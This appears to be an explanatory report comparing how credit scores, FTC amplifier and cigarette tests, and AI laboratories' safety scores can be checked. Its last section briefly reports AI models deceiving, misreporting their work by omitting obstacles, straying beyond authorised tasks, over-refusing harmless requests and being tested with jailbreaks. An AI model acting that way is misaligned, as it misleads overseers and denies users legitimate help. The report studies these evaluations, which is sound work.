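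### How a developer builds a score and checks it

A developer starts with people's credit records from a past date and finds out who fell at least 90 days behind on a payment over, say, the next two years. A statistical model then gives the items in the old records, such as late payments and the age of accounts, the weights that best separate those people from everyone else. These weights are the secret part. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes how its researchers built their own model from the credit records of a nationally representative sample of people.

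The developer then converts the predicted odds into points. Suppose a score of 660 means that 20 people repay for each one who doesn't, and that each additional 20 points doubles those odds. A score of 680 means 40 to one and 700 means 80 to one, so the share who fail to repay drops from 4.8% to 2.4% to 1.2%.

The developer validates the score by testing it on people whose records were not used to choose the weights. The table shows a hypothetical test on 1,000 borrowers.

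| Score | Borrowers | Later defaulted | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| 620 to 679 | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| 680 to 739 | 250 | 12 | 4.8% |
| 740 and above | 350 | 4 | 1.1% |

The default rate falls at every step, so the score ranks the groups correctly. Analysts summarise this ranking power with the AUC, as Epic did for its sepsis alert. For a credit score, the AUC is the chance that a random repayer outscores a random defaulter. In this example it is 0.80 if ties within a band count as half. Another common measure, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between the shares of defaulters and repayers who score below the same point. Here it is 49 percentage points, since 84% of the defaulters and 35% of the repayers score below 680.

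None of these calculations uses the formula. A lender needs only each borrower's score and repayment record, and it already has both.

A good ranking doesn't guarantee a particular default rate. The Federal Reserve points out that even the best-rated loans may default and that scoring only separates borrowers who are more likely to repay from those who are less likely. In a recession, the default rate could double in every score band while the order of the bands stayed the same, so a lender has to check the rate in each band as well as the AUC. The lender also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its evidence is weakest for the applicants it considers riskiest.

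### Metrics with no later outcome

Some AI products make predictions that a buyer can check in the same way, but others don't.

| Product | Later event to check against | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | Borrower falls 90 days behind | No record for people the lender refused |
| Sepsis alert | Patient develops sepsis | Hospitals define sepsis differently, and early treatment may prevent it |
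| Fall detector | Resident falls | Staff may not know about every fall |
| Hiring tool | New employee performs well or badly | No record for people the employer rejected |
| AI scribe | None | A reviewer has to decide what counts as an error |

A hospital could count the corrections doctors make to a scribe's drafts, but that would count only the errors they noticed. An invented symptom that nobody spotted would look the same in the records as a real one.

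Secrecy therefore does more harm with a scribe than with a credit score. FICO's formula is secret, but a lender can see for itself whether a borrower is 90 days late. Pieces' undefined "severe" rate is like a credit score whose developer also refuses to say what counts as a default.

### What the law requires in place of an open formula

US law does not make developers publish their weights. Instead, it gives lenders a reason to validate their scoring systems and requires them to explain refusals. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, defines an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" scoring system. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2022) lists four conditions:

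- The data come from a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
- The developer designed the system to judge creditworthiness in line with the lender's legitimate business interests, such as limiting bad debts.
- The developer used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
- The lender revalidates the system periodically and adjusts it as necessary to keep it predictive.

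A lender that buys a scoring system from someone else must still validate it on its own borrowers once it has enough experience with them, and a system that fails loses its status for that lender. *Comment for 1002.2*, an official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, sets no fixed interval for revalidation. It suggests calculating the delinquency rate for each range of scores, as in the hypothetical table above, or checking whether recent applicants still resemble the ones in the original test.

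The rule's four conditions only determine whether a lender may use age as a predictive factor, and a lender that meets them still may not count age against someone who is 62 or older. If a system fails the test, the lender can keep using it under tighter limits on age. Experian's *Study explores how frequently lenders validate credit scores* (2014) notes that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, separately recommends regular validation. In the survey it cites, however, only 40% of lenders validated their models every year.

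The duties to applicants are more specific. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses someone because of a credit score must disclose the score, the date it was created, the range of possible scores, the company that supplied it and the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. Mortgage applicants and people who receive noticeably worse terms because of their credit records are also entitled to see a score.

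Regulation B separately entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons for their rejection. "You did not reach our minimum score" is not sufficient. One accepted method is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed. Suppose those applicants average 60 points for payment history, 40 for length of credit history and 30 for level of debt. A rejected applicant who gets 25, 35 and 12 falls short by 35, 5 and 18 points, so the lender would cite late payments first and debt second. The lender can do this without revealing any other applicant's points or the full formula.

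These explanations help an applicant find a mistake in a credit record or decide which debt to pay off. They are not evidence that the score predicts well, and Regulation B doesn't require lenders to publish their validation results.

### The 2012 study of 200,000 files per bureau

People who buy their own credit scores may not see the number their lender uses. Congress told the CFPB to find out how much the two differ. The CFPB's *Analysis of Differences between Consumer- and Creditor-Purchased Credit Scores* (2012) used about 200,000 randomly chosen credit files from each of the three bureaus, with several scores per file. The CFPB compared a general-purpose FICO score, VantageScore, and each bureau's own "educational" score, a type that bureaus sold mainly to consumers.

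VantageScore then ran from 501 to 990 and FICO's scale from 300 to 850, so the CFPB first converted each score into a percentile. At one bureau, the median VantageScore was 750 and the median FICO score was 714. Someone with the median VantageScore could easily have judged it by FICO's standards and thought it was good.

The CFPB then sorted people into four bands, with boundaries at FICO scores of 620, 680 and 740, and checked how often two scores put the same person in the same band. The study's main results come from one bureau.

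| Scores compared | Same band | One band apart | Two or more apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO and educational | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Educational and VantageScore | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| FICO and VantageScore | 73% | 24% | 3% |

A person who bought an educational score and applied to a lender that used FICO therefore had about a one-in-five chance that the two scores would fall in different bands. Across all three bureaus and all three pairs of scores, the share of people whose scores fell in different bands ranged from 20% to 32%. The highest figures came from a bureau whose sample included very few young people.

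The average also hides large differences between bands. About 93% of people with FICO scores above 740 had an educational score in the same band, compared with only about 60% of those between 620 and 740, because a small difference in either direction could move them across a boundary. Roughly 10% of all consumers had an educational score in a better band than their FICO score, and 9% had one in a worse band.

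The correlation between the FICO and educational scores was 0.93, which a seller could have advertised as near-perfect agreement, but it was only 0.64 among people above the median. The CFPB explains that default risk ranges from roughly 0% to 5% in the upper half and from 5% to more than 60% in the lower half, and that models are less able to distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk than a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

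Someone who overestimates their standing may waste time on applications that lenders will reject. Someone who underestimates it may accept an expensive loan or not apply at all. However, the bureaus' trade association, the Consumer Data Industry Association, argued in *CFPB Clears Up Consumer Confusion About Credit Scores* that all scores built on the same principles would educate consumers equally well. That is fair for people with very high or very low scores, but much less so for people near a boundary, who had the most reason to check.

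### The 2017 orders against the three bureaus

In 2017 the CFPB penalised all three credit bureaus for falsely advertising the scores they sold as the ones lenders used, a practice that went back to 2011 or 2012. TransUnion sold VantageScores, which lenders did not typically use for credit decisions at the time. Equifax sold its own educational score, and Experian sold one called the PLUS Score.

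| Company | Score sold | Restitution to consumers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransUnion | VantageScore | More than $13.9 million | $3 million |
| Equifax | Equifax Credit Score | Almost $3.8 million | $2.5 million |
| Experian | PLUS Score | None announced | $3 million |

Regulators announced no such payments in the AI cases against Pieces, Workado and IntelliVision. But the restitution in the credit score cases doesn't measure the harm from the misleading scores alone. According to the CFPB, TransUnion and Equifax had also signed people up for subscriptions, usually at $16 or more a month, after advertising the products as free or, in TransUnion's case, for $1.

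Experian's advertisements mostly misled by implication. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2017) quotes one that invited people to "See the same type of information lenders see when assessing your credit". Experian disclosed that the PLUS Score was for educational purposes and was "not the same score used by lenders", but the notice was not always conspicuous and often appeared far from the claim. The order required Experian to put the disclosure where readers would see it without clicking a link, below a "What You Need to Know" label in type twice as large, and to collect data every year on whether its advertising confused people. Experian settled without admitting or denying the findings.

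A score can rank borrowers well and still mislead a buyer who wants to know what a lender will see, so the CFPB did not need to show that the PLUS Score predicted defaults badly.

The orders were harder to enforce. Courthouse News reports that TransUnion's order required it to warn buyers that lenders were unlikely to use VantageScore. In 2022 the CFPB sued TransUnion, alleging it had disregarded the order. The agency dropped the case with prejudice in February 2025, so it cannot bring the same claims again, and no court decided whether TransUnion had complied.

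### How the housing regulator tests competing scores

The mortgage market has the most formal test of secret scoring formulas. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders, and for years they accepted only older FICO scores. A 2018 law opened the way for competitors. The Federal Register (2019) lists the factors that the law requires the two companies to consider, including a model's accuracy, reliability, integrity and record of predicting defaults. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), turned these factors into a procedure in the eCFR's *Validation and Approval of Credit Score Models* (2019):

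1. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac invite applications. A developer pays a fee and certifies that its model does not use race, sex or other prohibited characteristics, or close stand-ins for them. It must also demonstrate that lenders use its score to make credit decisions.
2. Each company, or an independent tester it chooses or approves, runs statistical tests on mortgages it has bought. For accuracy, the score must rank borrowers by their risk of not repaying. In the first round, applicants had to meet a set benchmark, but later ones must be more accurate than the score already in use.
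3. For reliability, the score must stay accurate at two or more points in the economic cycle and be at least as reliable as the existing one. For integrity, the model must use data that reasonably cover the borrower's credit history.
4. Each company examines the score's effects on its own business, fair lending, competition and the cost of switching, and the FHFA reviews the decision.

The rule doesn't require a developer to publish its formula, but it prevents the developer from choosing the test loans or grading its own results. The process is slow, however, because the assessments in steps 2 to 4 can take 420 days, not counting the FHFA's final review.

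The tests may also favour challengers. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have repayment records only for mortgages they bought, which were selected partly by FICO score. In 2009, for example, Fannie Mae generally would not buy loans to people with FICO scores below 620. Excluding the people with the lowest FICO scores makes FICO look less predictive among those who remain, and tends to affect a competitor's score less. Comparing two hiring tools using only the people whom one of them had recommended would create the same problem.

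### FICO and VantageScore in 2026

The FHFA approved two newer models, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T, in 2022, but the market was slow to adopt them. In September 2026, FHFA director Bill Pulte ended a limited rollout and opened VantageScore 4.0 to every lender that sells to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (Once, 2026, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*). The three largest lenders offered it by early October, according to *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge debate heats up* (Finkelstein, 2026).

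*Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026) reports that 37% of September's applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting system included a VantageScore 4.0. That is a large change for a score the CFPB described in 2017 as not typically used by lenders. But these applications may also have included FICO scores, so the figure doesn't establish how many loans depended on VantageScore. A 44-year industry veteran quoted in *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules* (Once, 2026) expected VantageScore to take a long time to become standard.

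Adoption of FICO 10T is further behind. *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore* (Sinnock, 2026) reports that the Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, is moving towards adopting it in 2027, while Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had not yet adopted it. *Fannie, Freddie release FICO 10T historical data* (Finkelstein, 2026) reports that the two companies released that data in July. They also publish repayment records for many of their loans, so outsiders can compare scores with results without knowing the FICO or VantageScore formula.

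Competition between credit scores gives lenders a new way to make borrowers look more creditworthy than they are. Suppose two scores are equally accurate, each with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of 20 points. A lender that always submits the higher score will overstate the borrower's standing by about 11 points on average (20 ÷ √π), even though both scores passed the same tests. The errors in real scores overlap, so the effect would be smaller, but the same thing happens when an AI company tests several versions and advertises the best result. Sinnock reports that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac now have unified pricing for VantageScore 4.0 and classic FICO. If a 700 on one scale carries more risk than a 700 on the other, lenders would have a reason to choose the more lenient scale.

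A credit score also depends on which bureaus supply the records. Mortgage lenders have traditionally used records from all three. Finkelstein's October article reports a Bank of America Securities analysis which found that using records from only two raised borrowers' scores, whichever model the lender used.

### What AI companies and their buyers could borrow

A buyer can use the lenders' method for any AI product that predicts a recorded event. A hospital considering a sepsis alert could give the vendor past patient records with the outcomes removed, ask for a risk score for each patient, and compare the scores with what happened. The vendor would not have to reveal its formula. The records should be newer than the vendor's training data and should include only what staff knew at the time of the prediction. If a record shows that a doctor had already ordered treatment for sepsis, the software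 could appear accurate by detecting the doctor's suspicion.

Regulation B's requirement that lenders revalidate on their own borrowers would also be useful to AI buyers. A hospital's patients may differ from the vendor's test cases and may change over time. Hospitals could write periodic retesting into their contracts, with a right to cancel if performance falls below an agreed level.

The 2017 orders suggest asking who relies on an advertised number. If a vendor gives its product a "trust score" of 97, a buyer can ask whether any insurer, regulator or customer uses the score to make decisions, and whether the vendor itself would delay a release because of it. If neither is true, the score resembles Experian's PLUS Score. The FHFA's demand for evidence of use is a stronger version of this test. But use alone is weak evidence of validity, since many buyers may adopt a poor metric because others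 have.

Other features of credit scoring are harder to copy. Validation takes time because lenders must wait to see which borrowers default, but a scoring model can remain in use for many years. The 2012 study used a TransUnion version of FICO from 2004, and mortgage lenders were still using classic FICO models in 2026. An AI vendor may replace its product several times before two years of results are available. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also have repayment records for millions of loans and enough buying power to make developers submit their models for testing. Few hospitals or employers have comparable records or buying power.

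Validation against outcomes also doesn't show whether a model is fair, because a secret model may predict defaults well partly by using a proxy for race or age. The FHFA asks the developer to certify that the model uses no such proxy and assesses the score's effects on different groups, but outsiders who see only the scores cannot tell which items in a credit record cause a disparity. An employer buying a hiring tool would have the same problem and would need the vendor or an independent evaluator to test how each input affects the recommendations.

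## Whether one required metric ends the confusion

A lender can check a credit score against repayments, but shoppers rarely have such a record for the things they buy. The FTC tried to help them by backing a single measurement for amplifiers and another for cigarettes. Since 1974 it has required sellers who advertise an amplifier's power to publish a figure from a standard test, and this has largely worked. In 1966 it accepted a machine test for the tar and nicotine in cigarettes. Smokers could easily compare the results, but the results misled them for decades.

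### One amplifier, six wattages

An amplifier's power, in watts, helps determine how loudly it can play before the sound distorts. In 1974 the audio industry had at least seven common ways to measure power, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2010). Continuous power is the average power an amplifier can sustain on a steady tone. Music power is what it can deliver in a short burst. Peak power is the power at the highest point of the sound wave, which for a steady tone is twice the average.

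*The Hi-Fi Power Rating Hassle* (Popular Electronics, 1972) took a stereo amplifier that could sustain 10 watts per channel and listed the other figures a seller could quote for it.

| Advertised figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 10 watts | Continuous power per channel |
| 20 watts | Continuous power of both channels added together |
| 30 watts | Music power |
| 60 watts | Peak music power |
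| 80 watts | Peak power into a 4-ohm load instead of 8 ohms |
| 100 watts | Peak power with only one channel running |

The load is the loudspeaker's resistance to the current, and an amplifier delivers more power into a lower load. Running only one channel also raises the measured power, because that channel gets the whole power supply, which two channels normally share. Sellers could raise the figures further by allowing more distortion. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule Relating to Power Output Claims for Amplifiers* (2024) gives the example of an amplifier that produces 20 watts at 0.5% distortion and 30 watts at 5%.

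Buyers who knew the conventions could convert some of these figures. The FTC found that they had to subtract 10% to 25% from a music power rating and halve the result, which would turn the magazine's 30 watts into 11 to 14 watts, close to the real 10. But buyers first had to know which kind of power the seller meant, just as hospitals had to guess what Pieces Technologies was counting.

### What the 1974 rule fixed

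The Electronic Industries Association, a trade group, wanted a lenient standard. It proposed adding the channels together, quoting the highest power across the frequency range instead of the lowest, and leaving out distortion of 5% or less. The FTC rejected all three ideas. Its Amplifier Rule, which took effect in November 1974, required companies to test home equipment as follows:

- Run all channels at one-third of the rated power for an hour before measuring.
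- Test in still air of at least 77°F (25°C), so that extra cooling can't improve the result.
- Drive all associated channels, meaning those that work together in normal use, at full power at the same time.
- Sustain full power for five minutes at any frequency in the advertised range without exceeding the advertised distortion.

Companies had to show the resulting continuous power per channel more prominently than any other power figure and could not put it in a footnote. They could still choose the load, frequency range and distortion level, as long as they disclosed them.

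The hour of warm-up caused the most trouble. Wachner and Robbins (1975) explained in *FTC Power Ratings* that a common type of amplifier is least efficient at about 40% of its maximum power, so running it at one-third power produces a great deal of heat. They ran an amplifier company and welcomed the requirement because it would force competitors to build sturdier products. Robert Tucker of the manufacturer Dynaco replied in the same magazine that no home listener needed an amplifier that could withstand this. He also reported that some companies had weakened their amplifiers' protective circuits to avoid lowering their ratings.

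FTC staff had apparently chosen one-third power as a compromise between proposals of 10% and full power. The FTC cut the level to one-eighth in its *Trade Regulation Rule Relating To Power Output Claims For Amplifiers* (2000), and acknowledged that it had not known in 1974 how severely the original level would heat some amplifiers.

### Home theatre and the 2024 amendment

The FTC wrote the rule for two-channel equipment, but home-theatre equipment has five or more channels, and the FTC had not decided which of them a company had to run together in the test. It asked for evidence in 2000, then waited while the industry tried to agree on a test. The trade association's standard required only one channel at full power, with the others at one-eighth, and few companies adopted it. In 2007 the FTC announced that it would not enforce the requirement for multichannel equipment. It did not rule until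 2010 that companies must run at least the front left and front right channels together.

Sony had argued against running every channel at full power because film soundtracks rarely require it and manufacturers would have to charge more for equipment that could do it. The FTC had no evidence to the contrary.

The settings that companies could choose caused a second problem, even for ordinary stereo equipment. In 2021 FTC staff found one receiver on sale as both a 45-watt and a 100-watt model, according to the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule Relating to Power Output Claims for Amplifiers* (2022). Both figures came from tests:

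| Setting | 45 watts per channel | 100 watts per channel |
|---|---|---|
| Load | 8 ohms | 6 ohms |
| Frequency | 20 Hz to 20 kHz, roughly the range of human hearing | 1 kHz only |
| Distortion allowed | 0.08% | 10% |

A competing receiver produced 75 watts under the stricter settings, so a shopper who compared 75 with 100 would have chosen the weaker product. The FTC had made this mistake easier in 2000 by exempting most advertisements from disclosing the settings, although companies still had to list them in brochures and specification sheets.

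The FTC concluded that disclosing the settings was unlikely to prevent deception, because ordinary shoppers would not understand them or do the conversion. This is evidence against relying on disclosure alone, though it applies less to a hospital with technical staff than to someone buying a stereo.

The 2024 amendment therefore fixed all three settings at 8 ohms, 20 Hz to 20 kHz, and no more than 1% distortion including noise. The FTC had first proposed a distortion limit of 0.1%, but raised it after commenters pointed out that many vacuum-tube amplifiers could not qualify for any rating. Companies must label the result "FTC Power Output Rating". They may publish other figures in smaller type with the words "This rating was not tested under the FTC standard".

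The main evidence that the rule helped comes from people who use it. When the FTC reviewed the rule in 2020 and 2021, it received 550 relevant comments, and all but one supported keeping it. Many came from audio enthusiasts and manufacturers, who are not typical shoppers. Audioholics' *FTC May Kill Amplifier Rule* (2021) reports that after 1974 manufacturers competed to sell receivers with 100 watts per channel under the new test. It also claims that the FTC never enforced any part of the rule. If that is right, the rule worked only because companies were willing to follow it, and the receiver with two ratings shows how that could fail.

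### Cigarettes smoked by a machine

In March 1966 the FTC told cigarette companies that they could generally state tar and nicotine yields if they had measured them by the Cambridge Filter Method. In this test, a machine takes a two-second, 35-millilitre puff every minute until the cigarette burns to a set length. The FTC never required companies to publish the figures, but the major manufacturers agreed among themselves in 1970 to put them in advertisements.

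Officials knew that people didn't smoke the way the machine did. According to the withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2008), no test at the time could accurately imitate human smoking, so the FTC settled for one that would allow comparisons between brands. Most public health officials then believed that less tar meant less risk of lung cancer.

Manufacturers could lower the readings with tiny holes in the paper around the filter, which let in air and dilute the smoke. *Cigarette Design Features in Low-, Middle-, and High-Income Countries* found such holes in 82.1% of the filtered cigarettes it tested from high-income countries. If the holes supply half of each puff, the machine draws 35 millilitres but gets only 17.5 millilitres of smoke. A smoker can get all 35 by covering the holes with fingers or lips, or by taking a puff twice as large.

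Puffing faster also weakens the effect of the holes. Laboratories measure ventilation at the machine's average puff rate of 17.5 millilitres a second. According to *Approaches for the design of reduced toxicant emission cigarettes*, smokers tend to draw faster than that, and ventilation typically falls as the flow increases. *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco* adds that people who smoke ventilated cigarettes generally don't inhale less smoke, because they adjust how they smoke to get the nicotine they want, which researchers call compensation.

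Manufacturers used ranges of machine-measured tar to describe brands as "light" or "ultra low", terms the FTC had neither defined nor authorised. Many smokers believed these cigarettes were safer. *Association of cigarette design features with smoker characteristics and risk beliefs* cites American data from 2007 to 2012 in which smokers' levels of cotinine, a marker of nicotine exposure, did not differ between tar groups.

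Some manufacturers knew about the problem long before the public did. A federal judge ruled in 2006 that tobacco companies had falsely marketed light cigarettes as less harmful while recognising internally that they were not. In a statement attached to the 2008 notice, FTC commissioner Jon Leibowitz wrote that company researchers had found decades earlier that lower test readings did not reduce smoke intake, and that the companies never gave the FTC this research.

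### Why the FTC withdrew its guidance

The FTC asked the National Cancer Institute for help in 1994 and proposed changes to the test in 1997. Cigarette companies wanted to keep the existing test, while health agencies asked the FTC to wait for a broader scientific review. In 2001 the institute's experts found no evidence that 50 years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. Scientists still hadn't agreed on a better test by 2008, when the FTC withdrew its guidance.

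All four major American manufacturers objected. They argued that smokers would be confused without a familiar standard, and Philip Morris warned of a "tar derby" in which every company measured differently. Some suggested adding a disclaimer such as "results may vary". The FTC replied that the readings were already confusing at best. It had told smokers in a consumer alert not to trust the numbers, while cigarette advertisements implied that the agency endorsed them.

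Companies could still publish yields as long as they didn't mislead anyone, but they could no longer call the test "the FTC method". The machine test still influences cigarette design in the EU, which caps tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide emissions. Filter ventilation is one of the main ways manufacturers comply.

### Whether the test resembles use

The FTC designed the Amplifier Rule around conditions in the home. Where it misjudged them, as with the warm-up requirement, the test was too harsh, so buyers paid for heavier equipment than they needed. The cigarette test was too gentle, and smokers took in much more tar and nicotine than the label suggested. Making a test harsher than normal use is usually the safer mistake, as long as it doesn't change which product looks best.

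An AI error rate can be misleading in similar ways. A company may test its scribe on clear recordings of actors with one complaint each, while real patients interrupt, mumble and bring a relative. People may also change their behaviour in response to a better score, as smokers did. Suppose an AI scribe makes 10 errors per 100 notes and doctors catch 8 of them, leaving 2. A new version makes 5, but doctors come to trust it, read less carefully and catch 2. The advertised error rate has halved, but the errors left in patients' records have risen from 2 to 3 per 100 notes.

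To detect this, someone would have to count the errors in notes that doctors have already signed, which would be like measuring cotinine in smokers instead of tar in a machine.

### Designing a product to its test

A company that wants a higher rating under the Amplifier Rule mostly has to build a more powerful amplifier. There are exceptions, such as the weakened protective circuits that Tucker described, but the customer does get the rated power. Ventilation holes, by contrast, improved a cigarette's score without giving smokers the benefit the score implied.

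AI tests also have a weakness that amplifier tests lack, because a model can reproduce answers from its training data, as several did with SWE-bench Verified.

A company can also tune a product to the scoring rule without seeing the test items. Suppose an AI scribe's 100 notes contain 5,000 statements, 40 of them unsupported. The company adjusts the scribe to leave out the 500 statements it is least sure of, which include 30 of the 40. Unsupported statements fall from 40 to 10, but the notes also lose 470 supported ones. If regulators required only a hallucination rate, they would reward this change even if doctors needed the missing facts.

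### Whether anyone revises the rule

The FTC revised the Amplifier Rule slowly, taking ten years to settle which home-theatre channels to test and fifty to specify all the test settings. Meanwhile, the old test remained useful for stereo equipment because loudspeakers and human hearing changed little. The FTC never managed to revise the cigarette test. It admitted it lacked the scientific expertise to design a new one, and it had no authority over how manufacturers built cigarettes.

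A regulator that took ten years to update a test of AI customer-service agents would be testing products no longer sold. The FTC also declined in 2000 to develop a sound test for powered loudspeakers, saying it lacked the expertise and resources. A rule for AI would therefore probably need a technical body such as NIST to maintain the test.

### Replies from both sides

Supporters of required metrics can answer that the cigarette test failed because of how the FTC ran it. A testing body could keep its recordings secret, as NIST does with its photographs, and replace them regularly. To keep old and new scores comparable, it could run one unchanged scribe on both sets. If that scribe made 4 errors per 100 notes on the old recordings and 6 on the new ones, buyers would know the new set was harder.

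Secret tests would make memorisation much harder, but they would not have stopped cigarette companies from using ventilation holes to lower their test results. The companies didn't need to know which packet the laboratory would choose, because the machine always puffed the same way. A required metric would therefore also need audits that compare test results with what customers experience, and a regulator willing to change the scoring rule when the two diverge. For example, the regulator could add omissions to a required hallucination rate.

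Opponents reply that a single test never suits every product. The Consumer Technology Association petitioned the FTC in 2024 over the amended Amplifier Rule, objecting to the cost of retesting existing products and to the test's poor fit with soundbars and other devices with built-in amplifiers. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Reducing Anti-Competitive Regulatory Barriers* argues that uniform testing burdens small manufacturers. The FTC now takes some of these objections seriously. Its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) describes a report, under review at the White House budget office, that suggests considering exemptions for older stock and some integrated devices.

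The objection that one metric won't fit every product is stronger for AI products, which vary more than amplifiers. Separate tests for different uses, like the TPC's, would help but cost more.

Opponents can also point out that official approval makes a bad metric harder to remove. Cigarette companies defended the machine test partly because smokers had known it for over 40 years. A regulator could reduce this risk by giving the metric an expiry date and renewing it only if fresh evidence shows that it still predicts what users get.

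The Amplifier Rule applies only to sellers who advertise power, which partly answers the objection about cost. A similar rule for AI could require any vendor that advertises a hallucination rate to publish the standard figure more prominently than its own. Vendors with poor results could avoid the test by advertising no rate, but a hospital could still ask for the standard figure before buying.

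## Whether AI laboratories' own safety scores can be checked

No testing body sets a required safety score for the most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each build their own models, write most of the tests, choose the graders and decide which results are good enough for release. They publish the results in system cards (Google calls them model cards), and Anthropic's run to more than 200 pages. Readers have few ways to check these results.

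### What each company measures

The most recent card from the three companies is OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the models Astra and Sol. Its predecessor, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), includes tests of whether the model answers harmful requests safely, resists jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards), obeys restrictions and stays honest when its search tool is broken. OpenAI's *Evaluations hub* describes a program that grades the answers automatically. One of its metrics, "not_unsafe", counts the answers that contain no unsafe output.

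OpenAI gives some results as absolute figures. Its *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's summaries of alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend, are mostly comparisons. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one summary in which the two new models scored much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work.

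Anthropic's main measure of misuse is the harmless response rate, the share of harmful requests that the model handles acceptably. It also measures over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Both are absolute percentages. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that Anthropic ranks each new model against its own earlier ones, so its in-house alignment score is relative in practice.

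To assess biological risks, Anthropic asks teams to attempt research tasks with the model's help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. That figure has the same weakness as Microsoft's Copilot survey, because it records what users believed about the tool's effect.

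Google discloses less about the scores its changes are measured from. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives automated safety test results only as changes: −0.33% for content safety in answers about images, +0.11% for safety across languages and −0.08% for unjustified refusals. A fall of 0.33 points could take a model from 0.4% unsafe answers to 0.07%, or from 20% to 19.67%. Google also says that it has improved its tests, so the results are not directly comparable with those in its earlier cards, and readers can't add up the changes to track safety over several releases.

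### Harmful requests: three figures that don't line up

A buyer who wanted to know which company's model handles harmful requests best would find these figures.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Result | 97.84% harmless responses | 91.5% refused | −0.33% |
| Test material | Single harmful requests on many subjects | Jailbreak attempts seeking help with cyberattacks | Content safety in answers about images |
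| Form | Absolute | Absolute | Change from an earlier model |

*Section 8* takes Anthropic's figure from the company's April card. It is higher than OpenAI's, but jailbreaks are designed to be harder to resist than plain requests. OpenAI's model might have scored 99% or 95% on Anthropic's test. The companies also count different things as success. A model can give a harmless response without refusing, for example by declining the dangerous part of a request and offering safe advice on the rest.

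Even Anthropic's figures are hard to compare over time. A review of an earlier card, *Claude Opus 4.5*, reports a score of 99.78% and calls the test saturated. By the April card, Anthropic had added a category for illegal and controlled substances, split one category in two and merged two others. Changes like these can move an average even when the model's behaviour stays the same. If a model scored 99.5% in each of five equally weighted categories and 90% in a new sixth one, its overall score would drop to 97.9%. Anthropic had reason to make such changes. In its card for Sonnet 5, it explains that it updated one suite of longer conversations to keep up with new threats.

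The comparison within the April card is fairer. Mythos Preview scored 1.4 points below Opus 4.6, which means it failed on about 2.2% of harmful requests, nearly three times Opus 4.6's rate of about 0.8%.

A model could score 100% on refusing harmful requests by refusing everything, so that score should be read alongside the refusal rate for harmless requests. Opus 4.5 had an excellent score on harmful requests, but it also refused 0.23% of benign ones, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's best evidence is the statement in its *Safety Overview* that GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures, which rules out the explanation that the model simply became more cautious.

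### Which part of the product the score describes

Customers rarely use a model on its own. Companies add standing instructions and classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is available to organisations that apply for access. When Anthropic tested Opus 5, it also found that the model handled harmful requests differently in the company's own chat service, which adds instructions, than through direct access for programmers.

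SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before release. It reported in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that an early version with the classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, while every version with full safeguards refused every time. A tester could therefore have reported a refusal rate close to zero or of 100% for the same model, depending on which version they ran.

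The safeguards also complicate tests of ability. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in one outside test to an older model, Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis, which ran the test, included the older model's answers in the score. Vals AI published two scores, one that included such answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. For example, if Fable solved 70% of the tasks it kept and the older model solved 50% of the rest, the score would be 68.4% with the older model's answers included and 64.4% with refusals counted as failures.

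### Whether the scores decide anything

Laboratories' safety scores do seem to influence the laboratories' own decisions, unlike the credit score Experian sold to consumers, which lenders did not use. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI would have had little reason to delay a flagship product because of these tests if it treated them as advertising.

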